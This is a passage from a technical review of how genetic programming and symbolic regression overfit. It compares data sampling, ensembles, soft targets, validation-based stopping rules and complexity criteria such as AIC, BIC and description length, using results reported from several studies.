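N · H / log(N)

where N is the number of available records and H is the entropy of the target, which measures how unpredictable its values are. For two equally common classes H is 1 bit, so with 398 records the rule asks for at least 46 per generation. The bound is rough, and one has to know the target's entropy to use it. It doesn't explain the drug results either, since samples of three to nine molecules did well there.

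The drug problems differ from these in at least two ways that probably matter. They are regression problems, in which each record gives a distance from the target instead of a yes or no. They also have about 65 to 180 training molecules and 241 or 626 variables, whereas Žegklitz and Pošík had about 360 to 2,100 training records and at most 30 variables. By the reasoning behind Nomura and colleagues' bound, the drug problems give a search many more ways to fit noise and less data to rule them out.

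The size of the formulas supports the same conclusion. Standard GP grew deep trees in the drug experiments, while the median formula in Žegklitz and Pošík's experiments had 5 to 12 nodes, depending on the data set. Small formulas with such simple constants could not overfit much. On the breast cancer data, standard GP's median error was 0.065 on the training records and 0.076 on the test records. With so little overfitting, sampling could not reduce it much, but it still made selection less accurate.

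So sampling seems to help when standard GP overfits badly and to do harm otherwise. The 2004 software experiment fits this pattern, since most of the models trained without sampling overfitted on two of the releases. Žegklitz and Pošík concluded only that the benefit depends on the data. Testing this explanation properly would require running one GP system on both kinds of data and also varying formula size.

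### Choosing the records with more care

A random sample may contain several similar records and miss a rare one. Langdon and Harman (2013), in *Using Genetic Programming to Model Software*, dealt with this by sorting the training records into bins by the value to be predicted. They were evolving formulas that predict the output of BLAST, a program that looks up DNA sequences in the human genome. For one task, they had 2,357 sequences in 13 bins and drew up to 35 from each bin per generation, or 431 in total. For the classification tasks, each generation had 300 positive and 300 negative examples. The system generally used every record in a bin before reusing any. They had introduced random sampling to save computing time and found that it also helped generalisation.

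This kind of sampling, now often called down-sampling, is still in use, largely because it saves time. *Informed* down-sampling selects records that differ from one another, so that each tests something new. According to *ROIDS* (2026), it improves symbolic regression, but not consistently across problems. Because it looks for unusual records, it tends to pick outliers, which may be measurement errors. *ROIDS* therefore proposes excluding likely outliers before the selection. However, a rare but correct record can look just like an error, and excluding it would remove the kind of case that informed down-sampling was meant to keep.

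Lexicase selection varies the data even within a generation. To choose each parent, it goes through the training records in random order and at each one keeps only the programs that are best on it, or nearly so, until one remains. A program can become a parent by doing very well on a few records, even if its average error is mediocre. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) compares this with tournament selection when only 10% of the training records are available in each generation, a form of down-sampling. Earlier studies usually gave down-sampled runs many more generations to make up for the smaller samples. The 2025 comparison does not, because earlier work had found that down-sampling also limits overfitting and bloat. It also measures the generalisation gap separately, so any reduction in overfitting can be distinguished from the time saved.

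### Averaging several evolved models

Instead of changing the data during a run, one can run GP several times and combine the results. The reason this can help comes from splitting the expected squared error on new data into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias and variance describe how predictions would behave if the whole procedure were repeated many times, each time with new training data from the same source. At a given input, the bias is the distance between the average prediction and the true value, and the variance measures how far the individual predictions scatter around their average. Straight lines fitted to a curved relation have high bias and low variance. GP usually has low bias and high variance, since two runs can return completely different formulas even on the same data.

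Averaging reduces the variance. If M models each have variance v, and the predictions of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The average of ten uncorrelated models has a tenth of the variance of one model. If the models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten leaves 55% of the variance, and averaging even a million leaves about 50%. Averaging therefore reduces variance more when the models make different mistakes.

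Suppose three of four runs on the eleven noisy points return x and one returns x + 0.1 cos(10πx). A model picked at random from the four has an average excess error of 0.00125 on new points. The average of the four models is x + 0.025 cos(10πx), which has an excess error of 0.0003. But if all four runs return the cosine formula, their average is that same formula.

Bagging makes the models differ by changing their data. For each run, the system draws as many records as the training set contains, with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. With a large data set, each run gets about 63% of the distinct records. A formula that depends on a few noisy records will then appear in only some of the runs, and averaging the models dilutes its effect. Bagging would probably not help on the eleven points, because the cosine formula fits any selection of them exactly.

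Boosting runs GP several times. After each run, it gives more weight to the records that the last model predicted badly, and the final prediction is a weighted combination of all the models. This mainly reduces bias, since a combination of simple formulas can follow a relation that none of them can follow alone. However, records with large measurement errors are also hard to predict, so boosting gives them more and more weight, which can cause overfitting.

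Paris, Robilliard and Fonlupt (2003), in *Exploring Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, compared basic GP, GP with boosting, and GP with size-fair crossover, which is meant to slow the growth of trees. They suspected that overfitting comes from too much computing effort, so they varied the population size and the depth limit on one regression and one classification problem. They measured overfitting as the rise in test error from its lowest point in a run to the end of the run.

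Size-fair crossover gave results similar to basic GP. Under both, smaller depth limits did slightly better in regression and larger ones did better in classification, so the results don't support a simple rule about tree size. Boosting had a lower test error than the other two methods on the regression problem. On the classification problem its test error kept rising during the run, but Gonçalves, who reviews the experiment, notes that its overall precision was still more than twice as good as that of standard GP. A method can therefore overfit more than another, in that it moves further from its own best result, and still be the better choice. One problem of each type is too few to tell how common this is.

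An ensemble, which is any such combination of models, can come from a single run. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* also describes a version that keeps the 100 candidates with the lowest sum of cross-validation error and sharpness and averages their predictions. It predicted better than nine tuned competitors, including XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used systems that boost decision trees. Candidates from one run often share ancestors, so their mistakes are probably more strongly correlated than those of separate runs, which limits how much averaging can help.

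An ensemble is hard to read. The average of 100 formulas with 20 nodes each is one formula with 2,101 nodes. In the sharpness experiments, each candidate could contain ten trees, so an ensemble could contain 1,000. The paper does not recommend the ensemble when interpretability is the main aim. An engineer could still check how the predictions respond to each variable, but could hardly read the formula. Random sampling within a run avoids this problem because it still returns one formula, usually a short one.

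### Softer targets

Other methods keep the same records but change the values the programs have to match. In a 2006 experiment that Gonçalves reviews, Da Costa and Landry counted any output within an interval around the target as correct. On one regression problem, they tried nine interval widths, from 0.125% to 20% of the target function's range. The test error was lowest at 1% and stayed below that of ordinary GP until the width reached 10%. The formulas evolved with widths of up to 1% were the largest, so the improvement did not come from smaller programs.

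In the example with eleven points, an interval of 0.1 on either side of each measured value would give both x and the cosine formula an error of zero, so copying the noise would no longer reduce the error. But choosing this width requires knowing how large the noise is, and a much wider interval would also accept formulas that miss the trend.

Soft targets, a technique from neural network research, do not need an estimate of the noise. The system blends the measured values with the outputs of models from earlier in the run. This assumes that early models capture the trend before later ones fit the noise. For example, the measured value at x = 0.5 is 0.4. If an early model predicts the true value, 0.5, and both get equal weight, the new target is 0.45. If the same happens at all eleven points, the best-scoring formula has a wobble of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and its excess error on new points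 falls from 0.005 to 0.00125. An early model that predicts badly will pull the targets in the wrong direction.

*Soft target and functional complexity reduction* tested this idea in GP and found that it often reduced overfitting but never eliminated it. Combining it with a preference for formulas with a high input/output distance correlation eliminated overfitting on all the problems studied. But in the later comparison on 58 data sets, a penalty based on that correlation did no better overall than the unpenalised baseline. That comparison did not include soft targets, so the combination might still work where the penalty alone does not.

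## When should evolution stop, and which model should be kept?

Averaging many formulas avoids having to choose one, but most users of symbolic regression want a single readable formula. A GP run can produce 100,000 candidates, and part of the best one's low training error is luck, because it was selected from so many.

Igel (2013), in *A Note on Generalization Loss When Evolving Adaptive Pattern Recognition Systems*, describes three ways in which an evolutionary search can overfit. The paper deals with evolved learning systems such as neural networks, but the argument applies to formulas too. First, a model can overfit the data used to set its constants. Second, evolution can overfit the data used to compute fitness, even if other data set the constants, because the search reuses the same records in every generation. Igel points out that cross-validation does not prevent this, since it reuses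 them too. Third, whoever picks the final model can overfit the data used for that choice.

### Keeping the formula that did best on held-out data

*Backwarding* (Robilliard and Fonlupt, 2001) describes a simple way to choose the final model, applied to remote sensing. In each generation, the system takes the program with the lowest training error and measures its error on the validation set. It stores the program if that validation error is the lowest so far, and returns the stored program at the end of the run. If the population starts to overfit in generation 60, the remaining generations waste computing time but don't affect the result.

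The validation data do not influence which programs reproduce. This matters because breeding from the winners on a data set makes overfitting to that set much faster. A variant called Validation Start gives up this separation by using a weighted sum of the training error and the difference between training and validation error as its fitness. Žegklitz and Pošík found that validation data rarely helped. In their experiments, Validation Start was significantly worse than backwarding on two of the six data sets and better on none.

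The main drawback of a validation set is that the search learns from fewer records. Žegklitz and Pošík held back half of the training records for backwarding. The constants of the chosen formula are also fitted without the validation records. An analyst can refit them on all the data afterwards, but the search for a structure will still have used fewer records.

### How many candidates to validate

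In each generation, backwarding tests only the program with the lowest training error on the validation set. A program with a slightly higher training error might predict new data better, but backwarding would never test it. In *Population subset selection for the use of a validation dataset*, Rivero, Fernandez-Blanco and colleagues (2019) therefore tested different percentages of the population in each generation, always taking the programs with the lowest training errors.

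The experiments used two drug data sets, bioavailability and toxicity, and three medical or radar classification problems. One third of each data set was used to compute fitness, one third for validation and one third for the final test. Every run lasted 1,000 generations, because validation error can rise and then fall again. In most cases, validating a group of programs gave better results than validating only the one with the lowest training error, and the chosen programs were smaller. However, splitting the toxicity data into thirds left only 78 molecules for training.

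Validating the whole population is risky, because some program will probably do well on the validation set by chance. In the eleven-point example, the cosine formula fits fifty new points better than the true formula only about one time in 160. But if the run had produced 100 such formulas, with equally large wobbles unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one would beat the true formula is about 46%.

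Igel uses a standard bound to make the same point for classifiers. If N candidates are tested on v validation records, the probability that any measured error rate is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 · N · exp(−2 · ε² · v)

With 100 validation records and 95% confidence, a single candidate's measured error rate is within 13.6 percentage points of its true error rate. For the margin to hold for 200 candidates all at once, it grows to 21.2 points, and for 100,000 candidates to 27.6. Igel therefore recommends validating only promising candidates, such as the best program of each generation. Gagné and colleagues validated only the programs on the Pareto front for the same reason.

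### Rules for stopping a run

If the run returns the program with the lowest training error, the number of generations matters a great deal. Igel notes that one evolutionary method may generalise better than another *because* it ran for fewer generations, so a fair comparison has to examine the effect of the stopping time. With backwarding, stopping early mainly saves time, but a run that stops too early may miss the best formula.

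The simplest rule is to stop when the validation error first rises. In the 1990s, Lutz Prechelt found that real validation curves for neural networks almost always have several low points, so the first rise is a poor signal to stop. He proposed three kinds of rule, and Tuite, Agapitos and colleagues tried them on symbolic regression in *Early Stopping Criteria to Counteract Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2011).

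The first kind uses the generalisation loss, which is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest so far:

GL = 100 · (current validation error / lowest validation error − 1)

If the lowest validation error was 20 and the current one is 21, GL is 5%. The run stops when GL exceeds a threshold.

The second kind, PQ, divides GL by the recent progress on the training data:

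P = 1000 · (average training error over the last k generations / lowest training error in those generations − 1)

If the average is 10.5 and the lowest is 10, P is 50 and the quotient is 5/50 = 0.1. If training has almost stalled, with an average of 10.01 and the same lowest value, P is 1 and the quotient is 5. The run stops when the quotient exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that fast progress in training can repair a loss in generalisation. This assumption is doubtful for GP, where the training error may be falling quickly because the programs are fitting noise.

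The third kind, UP, checks the validation error every k generations and stops after it has risen a set number of times in a row.

Tuite and colleagues ran grammatical evolution 30 times on each of two target functions, a sine-based one and the cubic 6x³ + x² − 10x − 2. Whichever rule stopped the run, they kept the formula with the lowest validation error up to that point. The table shows in how many of the 30 runs this formula came from the generation with the lowest validation error of the whole run, and in how many it came from the generation with the lowest test error.

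| Rule | Sine: lowest validation error | Sine: lowest test error | Cubic: lowest validation error | Cubic: lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GL above 2% | 16 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| GL above 30% | 18 | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| PQ above 1 | 24 | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| PQ above 7.5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 12 |
| UP, 2 rises in a row | 29 | 27 | 22 | 14 |
| UP, 3 to 5 rises in a row | 30 | 28 | 30 | 17 |

The GL rules often stopped too early, even when they allowed the validation error to rise by 30%. The UP rules did best, and Tuite and colleagues recommend them unless a short training time is important.

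But running without any stopping rule would also give perfect scores of 30, because backwarding over a whole run always finds the lowest validation error. The UP rules may have done well only because they seldom stopped a run. On the cubic, even the formula with the lowest validation error of the whole run came from the generation with the lowest test error in only 17 of 30 runs. The validation points also covered a range twice as wide as the training points, so they tested extrapolation, which a validation set taken from the training data could not do.

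### Stopping without validation data

Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Unsure When to Stop?*, looked for a way to decide when to stop without holding back data. They used a form of geometric semantic GP that keeps only the best program and makes 100 mutated copies of it in each generation. These copies, whose outputs differ slightly from the original's, are its semantic neighbours. The search already computes the neighbours' training errors, so the stopping rules need no extra programs.

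The first rule stops the run when fewer than 25% of the current best program's neighbours have a lower training error than it does. Early in a run, the share is about half, because about half of all random changes move the outputs towards the targets. The reasoning is that improvements which are hard to find may make predictions on new data worse.

The second rule stops the run when fewer than 25% of the neighbours that improve on the current best program also have errors that vary less from record to record. A neighbour can have a lower total error but more variation. For example, if the current program misses four records by 2 each, a neighbour that misses them by 0, 0, 2 and 2 has a lower total error, but its errors are less even. If 40 of 100 neighbours are better than the current program and only 8 of those 40 have more even errors, the second rule stops the run because 8 is only 20%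 of 40. The first rule does not stop it, because 40% of all the neighbours are better.

Gonçalves and colleagues tested both rules on the three drug data sets, with 30 runs each and 70% of the molecules for training. They used either a fixed mutation step or a step computed to minimise the training error. The first rule doesn't work with a computed step because almost every neighbour then improves. The table shows the median error on the remaining molecules, with the median stopping generation in brackets.

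| Stopping rule and mutation step | Bioavailability | Protein binding | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of better neighbours, fixed step | 30.5 (519) | 31.6 (241) | 2,018 (81) |
| Evenness of improvement, fixed step | 33.7 (379) | 34.7 (38) | 2,042 (69) |
| Evenness of improvement, computed step | 33.6 (16) | 35.4 (2) | 2,065 (2) |

The first rule gave significantly lower errors than the second on the bioavailability and protein-binding data, but the errors on toxicity did not differ significantly. The first rule stopped later and produced much larger trees, with a median of 14,822 nodes on the bioavailability data. The computed step gave trees with median sizes of 327, 39 and 57 nodes on the three data sets. When Gonçalves and colleagues let the runs continue, the error on new molecules either rose or levelled off after the better stopping point.

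They also applied the rules to a similar method for building neural networks, where thresholds of 15%, 25% and 35% gave almost the same results. The threshold mattered more with trees. Under the first rule on the bioavailability data, a threshold of 35% stopped the run at about generation 100, and the median error was 35.4 instead of 30.5. On the toxicity data, a threshold of 15% let the run continue to about generation 260, and the error rose from 2,018 to 2,183. An analyst might therefore still need validation data to choose the threshold.

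The rules also cannot detect extreme predictions for new molecules, because they use only the training data. With the computed step, one toxicity run had an error of over 70,000, while the other runs averaged 2,136. As with local search, a computed step probably removes the protection of bounded mutation.

### AIC, BIC and description length

Another way to choose among finished candidates is to add a penalty for complexity to the training error, which leaves all the data available for the search. The standard criteria measure misfit by the negative log-likelihood, written −log L, where L is the probability of the observed data if the formula is true. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and their size is unknown, then apart from a constant

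−log L = (m/2) · log(mean squared error)

where m is the number of training points. For a formula with p fitted constants, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p · log m

Lower AIC and BIC scores are better. BIC has the larger penalty once there are more than seven points. AICc, a corrected version of AIC, adds 2p(p + 1)/(m − p − 1), which matters when there are few data points. With the eleven noisy points, this raises the penalty for the cosine formula's two constants from 4 to 5.5. The formula's better fit lowers its score by 11, so it still scores better than the alternative even though it copies the noise.

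All three criteria charge only for constants, whereas description length also charges for the structure. In the version by Bartlett and colleagues, it is

DL = −log L + k · log n + Σ log|cⱼ| + Σ (½ log Iᵢ + log|θᵢ| − ½ log 3)

where k · log n is the structure cost already described, for k nodes and n distinct symbols. The cⱼ are fixed numbers in the formula, such as the 2 in x/2, and the θᵢ are the fitted constants. Iᵢ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens when θᵢ moves away from its best value.

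Suppose a run produces a tree with 15 nodes and 6 distinct symbols, and another with 7 nodes and 4 distinct symbols. Their structures take 15 · log 6 = 26.9 nats and 7 · log 4 = 9.7 nats to encode. The larger tree must make up the difference of 17.2 nats through a better fit or constants with a shorter encoding. If the constants take the same number of nats in both trees, the larger tree's mean squared error has to be 29% lower with 100 training points, but only 3.4% lower with 1,000. If both trees have the same number of constants, AIC and BIC select the larger one however small its advantage in fit.

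The number of nats needed to state a constant depends on how precisely it must be stated. If the data determine a constant of 5 with a standard error of 0.1, I is about 100 and stating the constant takes 3.4 nats. With a standard error of 0.001, it takes 8.0 nats. A formula that fits well only when its constants have very exact values therefore needs more nats to state them.

Evolved formulas often contain redundant constants, so in a 2026 study Kronberger and colleagues calculated the constants' description length along combinations of constants instead of for each constant separately. A combination that the data do not determine then adds nothing to the description length. They also left fitted constants out of the node count, which improved results slightly. On some individual data sets, they found that a larger or smaller structure penalty would have been better.

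### A hundred false formulas for each true one

Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, compared these criteria on formulas that were certain to be overfitted. They generated 100 training points from each of seven known functions and added noise with a standard deviation 10% of the target's. They then replaced a random node of the true formula with a random subtree and fitted the constants from 100 starting points, repeating this until they had 100 false formulas with a lower training error than the true one. They tested the formulas on 10,000 noise-free points.

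They also tried a bootstrap estimate of the prediction error. It adds random noise to a smooth estimate of the targets, refits the formula 200 times, and measures how closely its predictions follow the added noise. The penalty is larger when they follow it closely.

Selecting by description length gave the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven functions when only the top few candidates were considered. Selecting by training error was the worst method on almost all seven. The table shows where each criterion ranked the true formula, with 1 as the best rank.

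| Criterion | Mean rank over seven functions | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 61.7 | 21 | 91 |
| Bootstrap estimate | 31.7 | 7 | 74 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4 | 15 |
| AICc | 7.4 | 4 | 12 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2 | 11 |
| Description length | 5.1 | 2 | 8 |

No criterion ranked the true formula first on any function. Some of the formulas ranked above it may have been nearly equivalent to it, and choosing one of those would do little harm to predictions but would mislead someone looking for a physical law. BIC ranked the true formula at least as high as every other criterion did on four of the seven functions, so description length's advantage in average rank is small.

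The true formula should have ranked last under training error, because every false formula was supposed to have a lower training error. Perhaps the true formula's constants were refitted before the ranking, which would have lowered its error.

On the sixth function, a ratio of polynomials, description length favoured formulas that were too simple. The bootstrap estimate did better there because it allowed larger formulas, but it did badly on two other functions and needs far more computing. Soltani and colleagues do not recommend the bootstrap estimate.

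The test favoured the criteria in some ways. Soltani and colleagues gave AIC, BIC and description length the true size of the noise, which an analyst would normally have to estimate, and they tried only one noise level. They also made the false formulas by mutating the correct one, so most contained large parts of it. A real GP run doesn't start from the correct formula and may never come close to its structure.

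### Choosing from real runs

Kronberger and colleagues tested the criteria on formulas that GP had evolved. They ran two-objective GP, with error and formula length as the objectives, 100 times on each of 34 data sets or variants of data sets. In each run, they applied all the criteria to the same Pareto front, so any difference in test error came only from which formula was selected.

They also tested a version of BIC that adds twice the structure term from description length. The table shows median test R² for some of the problems.

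| Data (training points) | AIC | BIC | BIC with structure cost | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman-1, artificial (50) | −1.829 | −1.633 | 0.825 | 0.796 |
| Friedman-1, artificial (1,000) | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Vineyard (31) | 0.219 | 0.269 | 0.556 | 0.573 |
| Cloud (64) | −1.963 | −1.192 | 0.791 | 0.796 |
| Distillation tower (3,136) | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.935 |

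With few data points, AIC and BIC often selected formulas that predicted much worse than using the average target as the prediction. Description length and the extended BIC avoided this, and with 1,000 points BIC did about as well as they did. Over all 34 settings, Kronberger and colleagues estimated an 88.8% probability that description length would select a better formula than AIC. The probability was 73.0% against BIC and 51.8%, practically a tie, against the extended BIC. The penalty for formula structure therefore seems to account for most of the benefit, and the extended BIC takes less computation.

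Description length was biased towards short formulas, most strongly with 50 or 100 training points. On one artificial problem, description length was lowest at about 23 nodes, the length of the true formula, but the formulas with the lowest test error had about 30. GP often needs more nodes than the true formula has to approximate it well.

The results for the distillation tower show a different limit of the criteria. The measurements form a time series that was shuffled before being split into training and test data, so test records have close neighbours in the training set. The criteria assume independent errors, but the errors here are not independent, and a formula that fits them in the training data may also do well on the test data. Kronberger and colleagues could not make GP overfit on these data, even with longer formulas and more generations. Billa and colleagues add that the usual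 justification for BIC and description length assumes the true model is among the candidates, which an analyst seldom knows.

A third comparison, by Ramlan and colleagues, was inconclusive. According to Soltani and colleagues, it used GP runs on 20 real data sets, and no criterion was reliable on all of them. Criteria that put most weight on accuracy often led to overfitting, and those that put most weight on simplicity led to underfitting. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the real data may not have met the assumptions about errors, or that the results depended on how the candidate models were produced. The second reason is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kronberger and colleagues also took their candidates from GP runs. However, more than half of their 34 settings used artificial data, and most of those had independent, normally distributed errors.

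Neither Soltani and colleagues nor Kronberger and colleagues compared the criteria with choosing a model on a validation set, so it is unclear how much an analyst gains by searching on all the data and choosing by description length instead of holding some back.

### Bayesian selection during the run

Kronberger and colleagues got poor results when they used description length as the only fitness score. Bomarito, Leser and colleagues (2022) had more success with a related score in *Bayesian Model Selection for Reducing Bloat and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*.

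Ordinary fitness measures how well a formula fits the data when its constants take their best values. Bayesian model selection uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over all the values the constants could have. Adding a constant improves the best fit but also adds many settings that fit badly, which lowers the average. The constant therefore raises the marginal likelihood only if the better fit outweighs the bad settings.

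The average depends on which values of the constants seem plausible beforehand, and for an evolved formula nobody knows this. If all values count as equally plausible, the marginal likelihood contains an arbitrary factor. The fractional Bayes factor removes it by dividing by a second average, in which the likelihood is raised to a small power γ:

q = average of L / average of L^γ, with γ = 1/√m

With 20 data points, γ is about 0.22, so roughly a fifth of the information in the data is used to set the scale for the constants.

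In each generation, the system pairs up the programs, and each pair has two children. Each parent then competes with the child most similar to it, and the child replaces the parent with probability

q(child) / (q(child) + q(parent))

A child whose log q is 2 higher than its competitor's wins about 88% of the time. The population stays diverse because each program competes only with a similar one, and the weaker of the two sometimes survives.

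Bomarito and colleagues tested this on 20 points from y = 2 sin(x) + 3, with seven noise levels from 0 to 1 and 50 data sets at each level. They allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so GP could not find the true formula but could overfit with long polynomials. Each run had 120 programs and 1,000 generations. They compared the new method with standard fitness, and also tested the Bayesian score and the random replacement rule separately.

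With a noise level of 0.5, test error under standard fitness fell at first and then rose steadily, while the formulas kept growing. Under the Bayesian score, test error stayed about level after the initial improvement, and the formulas reached a peak size and then became slightly simpler. They were also shorter on noisier data. The random replacement rule by itself reduced overfitting but did not eliminate it.

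Without noise, standard fitness gave lower test errors than the Bayesian score. A longer polynomial follows a sine more closely, and exact data has no noise for the extra terms to fit, so a penalty on length only makes the fit worse. A small amount of noise reversed the result.

A structure cost may explain why these runs differed from those of Kronberger and colleagues. Both groups tried a fractional Bayes factor as the only fitness score, but Kronberger and colleagues added a structure cost of k · log n, which Bomarito and colleagues did not include. Many of the runs with that cost ended with formulas that were too simple, and BIC, which has no structure cost, was the best of Kronberger and colleagues' single scores. But their method also lacked the pairing of similar programs, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered, and the 2022 experiment covers only one function of one variable.

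*Automated learning of interpretable models with quantified uncertainty*, a follow-up by the same group (Bomarito, Leser and colleagues), reports less overfitting than conventional GP in both numerical and physical experiments. The method also estimates the uncertainty of each formula's constants, so a user can see how precise a prediction is. Using the score throughout a run takes a lot of computation, because the averages require evaluating every formula many times with different constants.
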